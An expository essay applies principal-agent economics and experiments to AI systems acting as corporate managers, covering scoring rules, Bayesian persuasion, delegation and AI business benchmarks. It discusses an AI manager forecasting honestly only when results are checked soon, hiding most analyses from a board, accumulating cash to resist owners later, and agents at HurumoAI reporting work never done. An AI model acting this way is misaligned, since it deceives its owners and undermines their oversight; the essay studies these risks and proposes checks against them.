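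The owners also have to follow the coin toss when it selects the $50m project over the $100m one. If the manager expects them to take the better project whenever they see it, the manager will not propose it, and the worst case goes back to $50m. Guo and Shmaya suggest that an organization can build a reputation for honest randomization if people can see how it decided earlier proposals. The first owners to employ an AI manager might at least be able to use the reputation they had built with human managers.

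### Comparing forecasts with results

Owners who can't tell in advance what a project is worth may still be able to see how it turned out. In another version of Malenko's model, audits are too expensive to use, but a successful project sometimes immediately produces cash that headquarters can verify. Headquarters then adds money to the manager's account after a verified success and takes money out when there is no verified success. The less often successes can be verified, the smaller these adjustments should be, and if results never become visible, the account works as it does in the basic model. Malenko points out that the basic model also describes a manager who leaves before any results come in.

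Owners can also score the forecasts themselves. Suppose the plant is worth building only if the price of its product is high next year, which the owners will be able to see whether or not they build it. They ask the manager for the probability p of a high price. A year later they charge a penalty equal to a fixed stake times (1 − p)² if the price is high, or times p² if it is not. If the manager really believes the probability is q, the expected penalty, as a share of the stake, is

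q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, so the manager does best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper", and this one is the quadratic or Brier score. A manager who thinks the chance is 30% can expect a penalty of 0.21 by reporting 30% and 0.30 by reporting 60%. The owners don't need to understand the forecast to score it. Since a better-informed manager can earn a better score, this check does not get weaker as the manager's knowledge grows.

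The stake must outweigh what the manager gains from the plant. Suppose the owners build only if the forecast is at least 60%, and having the plant is worth $9m to the manager. Raising a forecast from 30% to 60% costs the manager 0.09 of the stake, so the stake must be more than $100m to prevent it. Raising it from 50% to 60% costs only 0.01 of the stake, which must then be more than $900m. Scoring is therefore least effective against small exaggerations, which are all a manager needs when a project is just below the threshold. The penalty must also be something the manager cares about. For an AI manager it might be a smaller budget or a worse evaluation, which would have no effect if the AI cared about neither.

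Forecasts of the plant's own earnings are harder to score, because an unbuilt plant has no earnings. A manager could avoid the penalty by forecasting low earnings, even for a good plant. The owners could offset the expected penalty by paying the manager a fee for each plant they build, but the fee would also make bad plants more attractive to the manager.

Long projects weaken the incentive further. To a manager who discounts the future at 12% a year, a penalty due in 30 years counts for about a thirtieth of its amount. The $100m stake would have to be about $3bn to have the same effect, and the manager would probably have left the job before the penalty came due.

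Owners could instead judge the manager's long-term forecasts by the accuracy of short-term ones. Suppose the manager gave each of 100 unrelated one-year projects a 60% chance of success, and only 45 succeeded. If the forecasts were right, 45 or fewer would succeed less than 1% of the time. With only five projects, the owners would learn much less, since two or fewer would succeed about a third of the time even if the forecasts were right.

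An AI manager might handle enough small projects to build a long record quickly. But a good record on one-year projects would not show that its 30-year forecasts were honest or accurate. A manager that wanted to keep control of the firm's cash could forecast honestly when the results would soon be known and exaggerate only when they were decades away.

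## How far a better-informed manager can persuade the judge

The shareholders in Stulz's model ignore what the manager says, but real boards listen, and an AI manager might argue its case better than any human executive. In theory, a judge who reasons correctly and knows the base rate of good projects will still approve only a limited number of bad ones, however persuasive the manager is. But this limit is loose, and if good projects are common enough or promise large enough gains, the judge could approve every project.

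### The most a rational judge will approve

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Everyone knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60%, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

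In this example, a manager takes the prosecutor's place and a board takes the judge's. The firm has $10bn and 100 proposed plants at $100m each. Thirty would gain the owners $10m each, and the other 70 would lose them $10m each. If the board knew which were which, it would build only the 30 that gain value, pay out the remaining $7bn and gain the owners $300m.

Suppose the manager instead commissions an engineering study that all 30 good plants and 30 of the bad ones pass. A plant that passes has an even chance of being good, which is just enough for the board to approve it. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume an undecided judge does what the persuader wants. Otherwise the study would have to be slightly stricter.) The firm builds 60 plants and pays out only $4bn. The owners gain nothing, because the bad plants lose as much as the good ones earn.

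No other study would get more plants built, because a rational judge's beliefs must average out to the base rate. If some results make the board more than 30% confident in a plant, others must make it less confident, or 30% was the wrong place to start. The board approves a plant only when its belief reaches the break-even point, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. If a good project gains G and a bad one loses L, the break-even belief is

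b = L / (G + L)

Let p be the base rate and A the share of proposals the board approves. Its belief is at least b for every plant it approves and can't be below zero for the rest, so A times b can't be more than p. The largest share it will approve is therefore

min(1, p/b)

With p at 0.3 and b at 0.5, this gives 60%.

Equivalently, the board will approve at most G/L bad projects for every good one. Losses on the bad projects can cancel the gains on the good ones, but on average the owners end up no worse off than if the board had refused every proposal. Proposing more bad projects doesn't help the manager. If an AI manager added 1,000 bad plants to the list, the base rate would fall to 2.7% and the board would approve at most 5.5% of the total, which is still 60 plants.

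The formula has no term for how much the manager knows or how well the manager argues. Greater skill may help a manager reach the limit, but it does not raise the limit.

### When the limit lets everything through

A good record can raise the limit to 100%. Suppose the manager's record on similar projects leads the board to expect 60 good plants in the next 100 instead of 30. Approving all of them now gains the owners $200m on average, so the board will approve any plant it knows nothing more about. If the board could tell the good plants from the bad, the owners would gain $600m and receive a payout of $4bn. The manager has no reason to help it do so because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show, a persuader gains nothing from evidence when the judge would already choose what the persuader wants. A manager with a good record who resists further studies may be trying to keep the board from rejecting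 the 40 bad plants.

Large gains have the same effect as a good record. If a good project gains ten times what a bad one loses, the break-even belief is 1/11, or about 9%. A board that expects 30% of such projects to be good should approve them all. With gains of $100m and losses of $10m, 100 plants would earn its owners a net $2.3bn on average.

The board is at risk if it takes the $100m figure from the manager. A rational judge treats the size of a gain like any other claim and asks how often projects of this kind earn that much. If only two plants in 100 would gain $100m and the rest would lose $10m, the board should approve at most 22. A board that believed the $100m figure and still expected 30 good plants would build all 100 and lose $780m. If no firm had tried a kind of project before, the board would have no base rate to use.

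### What the limit assumes

The limit protects the owners only if the judge has the right base rate. Suppose the board thinks 40% of 100 proposed plants are good when only 10% are. The manager commissions a study that all the good plants and two-thirds of the bad ones pass. The board expects 80 plants to pass, half of them good. In fact 70 pass, and 60 of those are bad. The owners lose $500m, although the board reasoned correctly from what it believed. Results from the first plants would reveal the mistake, but by then the board might have approved the rest.

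The judge must also interpret the evidence correctly, which includes taking into account that the manager chose the study. A board that took a pass as proof of quality would approve bad plants far more often than the limit allows. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason. Experiments are needed to find out whether human judges would reason well enough when facing a very persuasive AI system.

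Kamenica and Gentzkow's third assumption, that the manager can commit to a way of producing evidence and can't distort the result, favors the manager. They prove that no other form of communication gives the manager a larger gain. A manager who can't commit therefore gains no more than this and may gain much less.

Medical research is one of their real cases of commitment, because leading journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Owners could require an AI manager to register its studies too. Registration would stop the manager from hiding an unwelcome result, but the manager could still choose a study that many bad plants would pass. The board would have to choose the study itself to gain the full $300m.

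A second opinion may not help the board if the manager can plan for it. The board is exactly undecided about each plant that passes the manager's study, so even a little more information would be valuable, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note of their judge. But a manager who knows that the second opinion is coming can ask for an easier study. Suppose the second opinion identifies a third of the bad plants and never rejects a good one. The manager then arranges for 45 bad plants to pass instead of 30. The second opinion catches 15 of them, and the board again builds 60 plants and gains nothing.

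In this example the owners benefit only if the second opinion exposes more than about 57% of bad plants, so that fewer than 30 get through even if the manager recommends all 100. If it exposes 80%, 14 get through and the owners gain $160m.

### Unsupported claims and documents

Often a manager can make claims about an investment but can't prove them. Economists call this "cheap talk". In the standard model, from a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the adviser can send any message, true or false, without penalty. As in Stulz's model, the board learns nothing from an empire builder, who will recommend every plant, so if 30 of 100 plants are good, the board refuses them all.

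A manager's claims can inform the judge if the manager also dislikes bad projects. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) describes a manager who shares the judge's loss when a project fails but gets an extra private benefit when it succeeds. The manager has imperfect information about the project, and the extra benefit makes him willing to take chances that the judge would not.

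Suppose again that 30% of plants are good, and that a good plant gains the owners $10m while a bad one loses them $10m. With the simple kind of information that Garfagnini and colleagues use for illustration, the board should follow the manager's advice as long as his private benefit from a good plant is worth no more than $25m. If it is worth more, the board should refuse every plant, so the manager loses the good ones too. Such a manager would gain by committing to a stricter standard, if the board could be sure he would keep to it.

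If the base rate is already above the break-even point, the board should follow the advice however biased the manager is. The board would have approved the plant without the advice, and a manager so eager to build would advise against a plant only if the news about it were very bad.

Documents are more useful than words if the manager can withhold them but can't forge them. In papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied an adviser who can't lie but can leave things out. Suppose an engineers' report shows whether a plant will earn $8m, $9m, $10m or $11m a year, with equal probability, and the board gives the manager a bigger budget the more it expects the plant to earn. If nobody showed the report, the board would expect $9.5m. A manager with a report of $10m or $11m therefore shows it. The board then takes silence to mean $8m or $9m, an average of $8.5m, so a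 manager with a report of $9m shows it too. Only the $8m report stays hidden, so the board takes silence to mean $8m. Economists call this "unraveling".

The reasoning requires the board to know that a report exists. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that a manager can hide bad news from people who can't tell whether the manager has any news. Suppose 60% of plants are good and the board thinks there is a 20% chance that the manager has a report on any given plant. If the manager shows only the good reports, a plant with no report shown still has about a 55% chance of being good, so the board approves it. If the board thinks the chance of a report is above one in three, it does better to refuse such plants.

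An AI manager might use this uncertainty to its advantage. If it ran thousands of analyses and showed the board ten, the directors might not know what the rest had found. The owners could remove much of this advantage by logging every analysis the system ran.

For the 100 plants that each gain or lose $10m, the results are as follows.

| What the manager can offer | If 30 plants are good | If 60 plants are good |
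|---|---|---|
| Reports that the board knows exist | 30 built, owners gain $300m | 60 built, owners gain $600m |
| A study of the manager's own design | 60 built, no gain | 100 built, owners gain $200m |
| Only an empire builder's word | None built, no gain | 100 built, owners gain $200m |

The first row applies if the board refuses every plant without a report. When 60 plants are good, the board may be tempted to approve plants without reports, and the manager will then have no reason to produce any. If the board does insist on reports, it can easily keep to that rule, because every good plant will come with one and the board won't want to approve the others.

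### When the owners should let the manager decide

A board that knows too little to judge a recommendation may approve it, which leaves the manager with what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Their model also gives boards a reason to interfere less than they could, because a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding projects.

In the earlier version of their example, the superior's favorite project earns $100m and the subordinate's earns her $80m on average. Suppose he has a 90% chance of learning what the projects are worth if she never looks into them, and that this chance falls in proportion to how often she learns their worth. If she never looks, she can expect $72m. If she learns their worth 30% of the time, she can expect only about $65m, even before the cost of her inquiries. She does better than $72m only if she learns it more than about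 61% of the time.

An AI manager might search just as hard however often its board overruled it. Its owners would then lose nothing by checking its proposals, and this argument for leaving the manager alone would not apply.

Aghion and Tirole add that formal authority can be useful even to a superior who knows nothing about the projects. If one of the serious projects would lose her money, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled that one out, but only if he can prove what the projects are worth.

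Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asks whether a principal should listen to a better-informed agent and then decide, or let the agent decide. He finds that she should let the agent decide as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty.

A standard example helps to explain why. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) applies this kind of example to an investor and a financial adviser. The right amount to invest in a project is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100m. The manager knows the right amount but always wants to spend $10m more. In units of $100m, the manager's bias is 0.1. The owners' loss is the square of the error, so if the manager decides, the firm always overspends by 0.1 and the loss is 0.01.

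If the owners decide after hearing from the manager, they can't rely on an exact figure. They would subtract $10m from it to correct for the bias, and the manager would add more to make up for that. The most the manager can credibly tell them is whether the right amount is below or above $30m. They then invest $15m if it is below and $65m if it is above. A manager who knows that the right amount is exactly $30m wants $40m, which is halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. The owners' average loss is

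(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

This is about three times the loss from letting the manager decide. The next table shows the losses as typical errors in dollars (the square root of the average squared error) and adds a case in which the owners know even less.

| Who decides | Right amount between zero and $100m | Right amount between zero and $200m |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, without hearing the manager | $28.9m | $57.7m |
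| Owners, after hearing the manager | $17.6m | $25.2m |
| Manager | $10m | $10m |

When the owners' uncertainty doubles, the manager's informational advantage doubles too, but the owners' loss from deferring to the manager stays the same because it depends only on the manager's bias. The owners should take the decision back if the bias is more than $28.9m in the first column, or $57.7m in the second. A greater informational advantage is therefore a reason to defer more, if the bias stays the same.

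That condition fails when the manager is an empire builder, who always wants to spend all the available cash. Such a manager would invest $100m whatever the right amount was, with a typical error of $57.7m. That is twice the error the owners would make by deciding alone, and it would grow with the cash in the firm. This suggests that the case for deferring to an AI manager would also be weaker if greater ability led it to want larger projects.

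Both sides lose when the manager can't commit to telling the truth. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's reasoning, a manager who could commit in advance would choose to reveal everything in this example, and the owners would then always invest the right amount. The manager would be $10m short every time, which is better for him than a choice between $15m and $65m. An AI manager that kept its bias, but that owners could somehow verify to be honest, might therefore still serve them better than one to which they had to hand over the decision.

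Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. His result concerns choices of degree, such as how much to spend, so it does not apply to every decision about a project. If the choice is only whether to build a plant, Garfagnini and colleagues find that an uninformed board does equally well by listening or by delegating, as long as the advice is worth following. Otherwise, a board that kept the decision can still refuse.

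Keeping the decision is even better for the board if it has some information of its own. It can then decide alone when its evidence is strong and follow the manager otherwise. Requiring both to vote yes works less well. The manager's vote then matters only when the board also votes yes, so the manager can be less careful.

### Whether smarter managers take more from owners

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that greater intelligence alone gives little reason to expect worse agents. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as reported profit, while people gradually lose control. In one of Christiano's examples, investors have advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.

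Hanson treats this as a principal-agent problem. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra income they get because their principals can't see everything they know and do. He thinks it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI systems do twice as much for us, we may lose twice as much to them and still be better off. He writes that economists have found many things that make agency harder, but greater intelligence in the agent, all else equal, is not one of them. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses are typically modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage a kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off on average with more capable candidates.

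The results above support Hanson up to a point. The limit on how far a rational judge can be persuaded does not rise with the manager's skill, and the loss from deferring does not rise with the manager's knowledge. But other factors may change as an AI manager becomes more capable. Hanson lists several things that make agency harder, including information hidden from principals, more unusual agents, and agents who can coordinate easily. A very capable AI manager would probably know more that its owners did not, and copies of one system might coordinate easily.

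In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replied that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI agents from abusing their position. He doubted that anyone could count on this. For a company, the objection applies to every arrangement that relies on someone outside the company, including the fixed payout that a court enforces.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They searched extensively and spoke with several economists who study contracts, but found only two. They also point out that small changes in assumptions can reverse the results of agency models, so findings about employees may not apply to AI systems. One reader wished they had described how they searched, since much of their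 case rests on what they did not find.

They also object that most agency models have a principal who knows everything the agent could do. Such models leave out cases in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody had considered. The limit on persuasion has the same weakness. The board in the example thinks that a bad plant loses $10m. If a bad plant would really lose $90m, for a reason the board had not considered, the break-even belief would be 90% instead of 50%. The board would still approve the same 60 plants, and the owners would lose $2.4bn.

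Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not require unusually large agency rents. AI systems could gain wealth and influence through ordinary rents and do harm later with what they had gained. Similarly, an AI manager that kept slightly too much cash each year might cost the owners little by the usual measures while gaining more power to resist them later, because it would control more assets.

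Hanson objected that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his position. He wrote that he had put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different, but had not called the economic literature strong evidence against Christiano. Another commenter pointed out that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if existing models had missed much by leaving it out. Carlier and Davidson replied that, according to the economists they had asked, such models teach little because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions.

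*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agency theory suits AI agents built on language models, because they can have hidden information and goals that differ from their principals'. It cites evidence that such agents sometimes pursue covert goals and are willing to deceive people. This evidence is a reason to expect a bias in an AI manager, but it does not contradict Hanson, whose claim was about making agents smarter while keeping everything else, including their goals, the same.

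Carlier and Davidson think new models could estimate how much AI agents would take from their principals. They suggest that agents should take more when tasks are more complex and monitoring is weaker, but less when there is competition, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another skilled worker. Owners might therefore limit what an AI manager could take by having rival systems compete for its job, as long as the rivals did not coordinate.

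## Experiments with human and AI managers who hold private information

In Stulz's model shareholders ignore their manager, and in Malenko's headquarters has to pay for audits, because the managers in both models exaggerate whenever it benefits them. Accounting researchers have tested since the 1980s whether people behave this way. They tell a participant what a project costs and let the participant ask an owner for the money. On average, participants ask for more than the project costs, but much less than they could. The main tests of AI systems as managers instead measure whether the system can keep a business going at all.

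### How much managers ask for

Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, ran an experiment with 120 students, half acting as managers and half as owners. Each project brought in 200 experimental dollars and was equally likely to cost any whole amount from 0 to 200. Both sides knew this, but only the manager saw the actual cost. The manager proposed a budget, and the owner accepted or rejected it. If the owner accepted, the manager kept the difference between the budget and the actual cost, which accountants call slack, and the owner got 200 minus the budget. If the owner rejected it, neither earned anything from the project, but the manager still received a salary of 100.

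Suppose the project costs 80, leaving a gain of 120 to share. A manager who cares only about money will ask for 199, and an owner who cares only about money will accept, because 1 is better than nothing. An honest manager asks for 80 and leaves the owner the whole 120. A request for 140 splits the gain equally.

The pairs changed after each of 20 rounds, and owners never learned the true cost, so managers had no reputation to protect. Each participant received cash for one round chosen at random, with one real dollar for every five experimental dollars.

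Douthit and Stevens required some managers to state the project's cost as a fact and had others offer the owner an amount of profit. The payoffs are the same either way, but an offer can't be a lie. They also varied whether managers knew how much money the owner had started with. Those who knew could compare the owner's earnings with their own. The last three columns of the table show how the 99.6 experimental dollars that the average project was worth were divided.

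| What the manager did and knew | Slack claimed, as share of slack available | Budgets rejected | Owner's gain | Manager's gain | Lost through rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a profit, knew owner's pay | 56% | 34% | 35.0 | 44.6 | 20.0 |
| Stated a cost, knew owner's pay | 49% | 22% | 44.7 | 39.4 | 15.5 |
| Offered a profit, did not know owner's pay | 61% | 32% | 30.3 | 48.9 | 20.4 |
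| Stated a cost, did not know owner's pay | 41% | 29% | 49.1 | 32.4 | 18.1 |

Managers in every group left the owner a large part of the gain. Having to state a cost reduced the slack they claimed by 20 percentage points when they did not know the owner's pay, and by about 7 points, which is only marginally significant, when they did. Douthit and Stevens think managers who can compare earnings focus more on dividing the money fairly. An honest manager in this game gives the owner everything the project earns, so a manager who wants an even split has to lie to get it.

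Managers also differed widely. In the group that claimed 41% on average, the standard deviation was 26 percentage points, so some managers took very little and others took most of what was available.

Every project was worth making, since none cost more than it brought in. Yet owners rejected between 22% and 34% of the budgets, which destroyed 16% to 20% of the total gain. Some of these rejections were probably punishment. In a second experiment, Douthit and Stevens found that owners were more likely to reject a budget of a given size if the manager had stated it as a fact, even though rejecting it cost the owners money too. Owners in that experiment could also set the manager's salary. Better-paid managers claimed less slack, but the savings did not cover the higher pay.

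### What made managers more or less honest

Young (1985) and Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser (2001) found that people claim less slack than they could. According to Douthit and Stevens, the early experiments let the manager set the budget without the owner's approval and treated all unclaimed slack as a sign of honesty. But managers may also leave slack unclaimed out of fairness.

*The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals* (Rankin, Schwartz and Young, 2008) introduced the comparison between stating a cost and making an offer to separate the two motives, and also varied who had the final say. Having to state a cost reduced slack when the manager had final authority, but made no difference when the superior did. Rankin and colleagues suggest that a manager whose superior can refuse the budget sees it as a negotiation in which each side looks after itself, rather than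 as a question of right and wrong.

Any rule that puts a judge over the manager may make the manager's statements less honest, because the judge can refuse. Douthit and Stevens found a weaker effect. Owners in their experiment could also reject budgets, but having managers state a cost still made them claim less. One difference is that the managers' salaries came out of the owner's money, whereas Rankin and colleagues paid the salaries themselves.

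In experiments outside budgeting, people give up even more of what they could gain by lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, in which people could earn more by misreporting something that only they had seen. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of the possible gain. The result held when researchers raised the stakes 500-fold or repeated the task up to 50 times. However, even the largest sums in laboratory experiments are far smaller than the cost of a $100m plant.

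Managers may find it easier to exaggerate when other people benefit too. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) expected managers to report less honestly when they shared the slack with other employees, because sharing the gain makes a lie easier to justify, and found that they did. Jensen's growth-minded executives are in a similar position, since new projects create posts and promotions for their subordinates.

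Another possibility is that managers mostly want to seem honest. *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?* (Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens, 2019) tested this with a game in which an investor decides whether to entrust money to a manager. The money grows tenfold, minus a random production cost that only the manager sees. The manager then chooses their own pay, returns the rest and sends the investor a report. In one group, the report showed only the amount returned. In a second, it accurately showed production costs and the manager's pay. In a third, it showed both figures, but the manager could report pay as production costs.

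Managers returned more when the report revealed their pay accurately. When they could relabel their pay, they passed off part of it as production costs and returned no more than when the report showed only the total. Those who relabeled more tended to return less. On average, the managers did not consider the relabeling dishonest, but the investors did.

In a second experiment, managers could choose between the detailed report and one that showed only the total. A manager who disliked lying but wanted high pay could have chosen the total-only report and said nothing false. About 70% of managers chose the detailed report, and many of them then falsified it.

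The investors underestimated how much managers had moved. Those who received the detailed but unreliable reports also based their later investments less on the returns they had earned than investors who saw only the total did. A persuasive breakdown of the figures can therefore make people pay less attention to results, which is a risk for owners who plan to compare a manager's forecasts with those results.

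### What partial honesty is worth to the owner

An owner facing a completely selfish manager can expect almost nothing in the budget game, because the manager always asks for nearly 200. The owner would do better to announce beforehand that every project gets a budget of 100. The manager would then accept only the projects that cost less than 100, about half of them, and the owner would gain 100 from each, or 50 on average across all projects. The projects that cost more than 100 would never happen, which would waste a quarter of the total gain. Like Stulz's spending limit, a fixed budget works without anyone having to believe the manager.

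Owners in the group with the most honest managers gained 49.1 on average without a fixed budget, and a smaller share of the total gain was wasted. Partial honesty therefore gained them about as much as the best fixed budget would have with a selfish manager.

An owner who simply funds every request keeps whatever share of the gain the manager leaves. If s is the share of available slack that the manager claims, the owner gains on average

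100 × (1 − s)

Trusting the manager is better than a fixed budget of 100 if s is below one half. Managers who had to state a cost claimed 41% or 49%, and those who made an offer claimed 56% or 61%. So in this game, whether the owner should trust the manager or set a limit could depend on the form of the request. The comparison is rough, since these managers knew that the owner might reject the budget, and they might have claimed more from an owner who always accepted.

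Partial honesty also changes what a board can learn from a forecast. Suppose a $100m plant must earn $10m a year to be worth building, the most anyone could plausibly claim it will earn is $12m, and a manager always exaggerates by 41% of the distance between the truth and $12m. If the plant will really earn $5m a year, the manager forecasts $7.9m and the board rejects it. If it will earn $9m, the manager forecasts $10.2m and the board approves it. The only bad plants the board approves are those that will earn between about $8.6m and $10m, and none of them loses more than $14m. A completely dishonest manager would also get the $5m plant approved, at a loss of $50m.

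Partial honesty prevents the largest mistakes but does little to stop the board from approving projects that fall just short of being worthwhile. The board could avoid all mistakes if it knew how much the manager exaggerated and subtracted that amount, but managers in the experiments varied so much that an average would be a poor guide to any one of them.

None of these results shows how honest an AI manager would be. Human restraint comes from upbringing, conscience and concern for what others think, while an AI system's would have to come from its training. But owners could test an AI system in thousands of budget games before employing that same system, which they can't do with a chief executive.

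### Three ways to waste the owners' money

If an AI manager builds the plant that will earn $9m a year, it may have misjudged the plant's earnings, which is incompetence. It may have known the right figure and given the board a different one, which is false reporting. Or it may have an overinvestment bias and favor building the plant whatever it earns. A manager with this bias will often report falsely too, but it doesn't have to if nobody asks for its reasons.

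Progress in AI should reduce the first problem but could make the other two worse. A more capable system will make fewer mistakes about the plant, but if its goals favor building the plant anyway, it will also be better at finding an argument for doing so.

The budget experiments detect false reporting well. The researchers tell the manager the exact cost, so a false report is unlikely to come from incompetence. But the experiments can't detect a bias toward overinvestment. Every project is worth making, so a manager can't invest too much, and the manager's gain is the slack. An empire builder wants the project itself and might ask for no slack.

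### An AI system as finance chief

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, tested whether large language models could manage the finances of a simulated company for eleven years. Their test, EnterpriseArena, puts the model in charge of a consumer lender that starts with $15m in cash. Each month the model can close the books to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, try to raise money from lenders or new shareholders, or do nothing. Raising money can fail, and when it succeeds the cash arrives one to six months later. If the company runs out of cash, the simulation ends with a score of zero.

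Eleven models took part, and only 16% of the runs reached the end. That figure seems to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs, because the other ten models survived eight of their 50 runs. Five models, including GPT-5.4, never survived. The small Qwen3.5-9B did best, surviving four of five runs, while a version of Qwen3.5 more than forty times its size survived only one.

Two finance professionals also played the game and survived every time. Their average score was $152.2m, against $78.8m for Qwen3.5-9B. Han and colleagues say these players had at least 8 and 14 years of experience, and they describe the two experts who checked the simulator the same way. If they were the same people, they may have known what to expect, which would have given them an advantage over the models.

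Most of the failures had little to do with judging investments. GPT-5.4 checked the company's position only at the start and did nothing in 99% of the months until the cash ran out. The large Qwen model kept making forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until the cash was almost gone. Most failures came in months 40 to 60, when the simulated economy turned down. The professionals had prepared for the downturn by building up more than $150m in cash.

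A model that survived could do well. GLM-5 got through only one run in five, but its average score of $29.2m implies that this run scored about $146m, close to the professionals' average. A system that did this every time would be far better than the survival rates suggest. Han and colleagues ran the test in early 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. A monthly reminder to review the accounts might also have helped a model like GPT-5.4.

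EnterpriseArena tests the model's competence. The model reports to nobody, so it has no occasion to deceive an owner. The test also can't reveal an overinvestment bias, because the model never chooses between projects and cannot return cash to shareholders.

The scoring could even reward such a bias. A company's score is five times its revenue in the last year, plus its remaining cash, minus a small charge for gathering information. The formula does not subtract unpaid debt or the share of the company owned by new investors. A model that raised another $50m from new shareholders and left it in the bank would score $50m more, without making the original owners any richer.

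The professionals' results show how much this score can differ from what Jensen had in mind. On average they raised $131.1m from new shareholders and $76m in debt, and about nine-tenths of their final score was cash. Even if they had repaid all the debt, shareholders would have put in about $146m, including the opening $15m, for a company with a final score of $152.2m after eleven years. At a 10% cost of capital, $152.2m in eleven years is worth only about $53m today. The professionals played well, because surviving required a large reserve, and Myers and Majluf would recognize the reasons for holding one. But an owner applying the NPV test would not have wanted to finance the company.

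### An AI system dividing money between businesses

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice between projects. In its test, CEO-BENCH, a model acts as the chief executive of a company with several businesses and decides how much of its resources to move from one to another. Four senior executives give the model conflicting advice. For example, the finance chief may know that credit is tight, while the marketing chief sees an opportunity that will soon pass.

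The five models in the test were small or old by 2026 standards. Gemma-4-27B had the highest overall score, 74 out of 100, and Nemotron-9B had the lowest, 64. All five scored higher on producing a plan that obeyed the company's constraints (79 to 93) than on deciding how much to move (58 to 70). Models that took more account of the conflicting advice tended to act less decisively.

Dai and colleagues also identify "single-advisor capture", in which the model follows one executive and neglects the rest. This matters for an AI manager because it would have to judge proposals from people or other systems that knew more about their own part of the business. If it always followed the technology chief, it might spend far too much on technology without having that goal. The company's owners would see the same spending as under an empire builder, but replacing the technology chief might be enough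 to stop it.

The evidence for differences between models is weak. Each model tried each of the 13 scenarios only once, and the scenarios span four levels of difficulty, so a model's score for each level is based on about three attempts. Nemotron-9B had the lowest score overall but the second highest on the hardest level. Dai and colleagues suggest that some models may find extreme conflicts easier to read, but with so few attempts the result could be due to chance.

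The advisers' information is also not really private. A single model works through all four points of view and then makes the decision, so no adviser can hide anything from the chief executive. CEO-BENCH can therefore reveal poor judgement, but not false reporting by an adviser with something to gain.

The test can't detect a general tendency to invest too much either, because the model must give whatever it takes from one business to another business and can't pay it out to shareholders. A model that would never return money to shareholders could still get a perfect score. The test also gives credit for moving resources boldly when conditions call for it.

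### Small businesses run by AI systems

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of an AI manager in a live business, where mistakes cost real money and the people dealing with the AI system have their own interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and published the report, worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in real businesses. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and people did the physical work.

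The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it paid, and employees talked it into discounts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The business did much better in a second phase, with newer models and better tools.

Much of this was incompetence, but the discounts suggest a bias different from empire building. Anthropic thought that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. If so, an AI manager in a large company could overinvest by agreeing too readily when division heads ask it to fund their projects.

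At HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents, the agents reported work that nobody had done. An owner who relied on such reports might put more money into a product because of tests that never took place. A language model may produce a plausible but false progress report to gain something, or only because someone asked for a report. To tell which, one would have to vary what the agent stood to gain and see whether its false reporting changed.

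Neither business had much cash to invest or a range of large projects to choose from, so we can learn little from either about how an AI manager would treat free cash flow. Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company for an AI system to run would come closer to the case Jensen described if the company made more cash than it needed and its owners could ask for the money back.

### How to test for an overinvestment bias

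A change to the budget game would let researchers test for the bias directly. Suppose each project still brings in 200 but may cost anything from 0 to 400, so that half of the projects are bad. The AI system sees the exact cost and decides alone whether to go ahead, and any money it does not spend goes to the owners. A merely careless system should reject good projects about as often as it funds bad ones. If 600 of the system's 1,000 mistakes were funding bad projects, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Optimism about costs could not explain the imbalance either, because the system knew every cost exactly.

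Researchers could then repeat the test with different instructions. In one version they would tell the system that the owners will rate it on their returns, and in the other that the owners will rate it on the size of the company. If the system funded more bad projects in the second version, the owners could remove at least part of the bias by changing how they rated it. A bias that appeared in both versions would be harder to remove.

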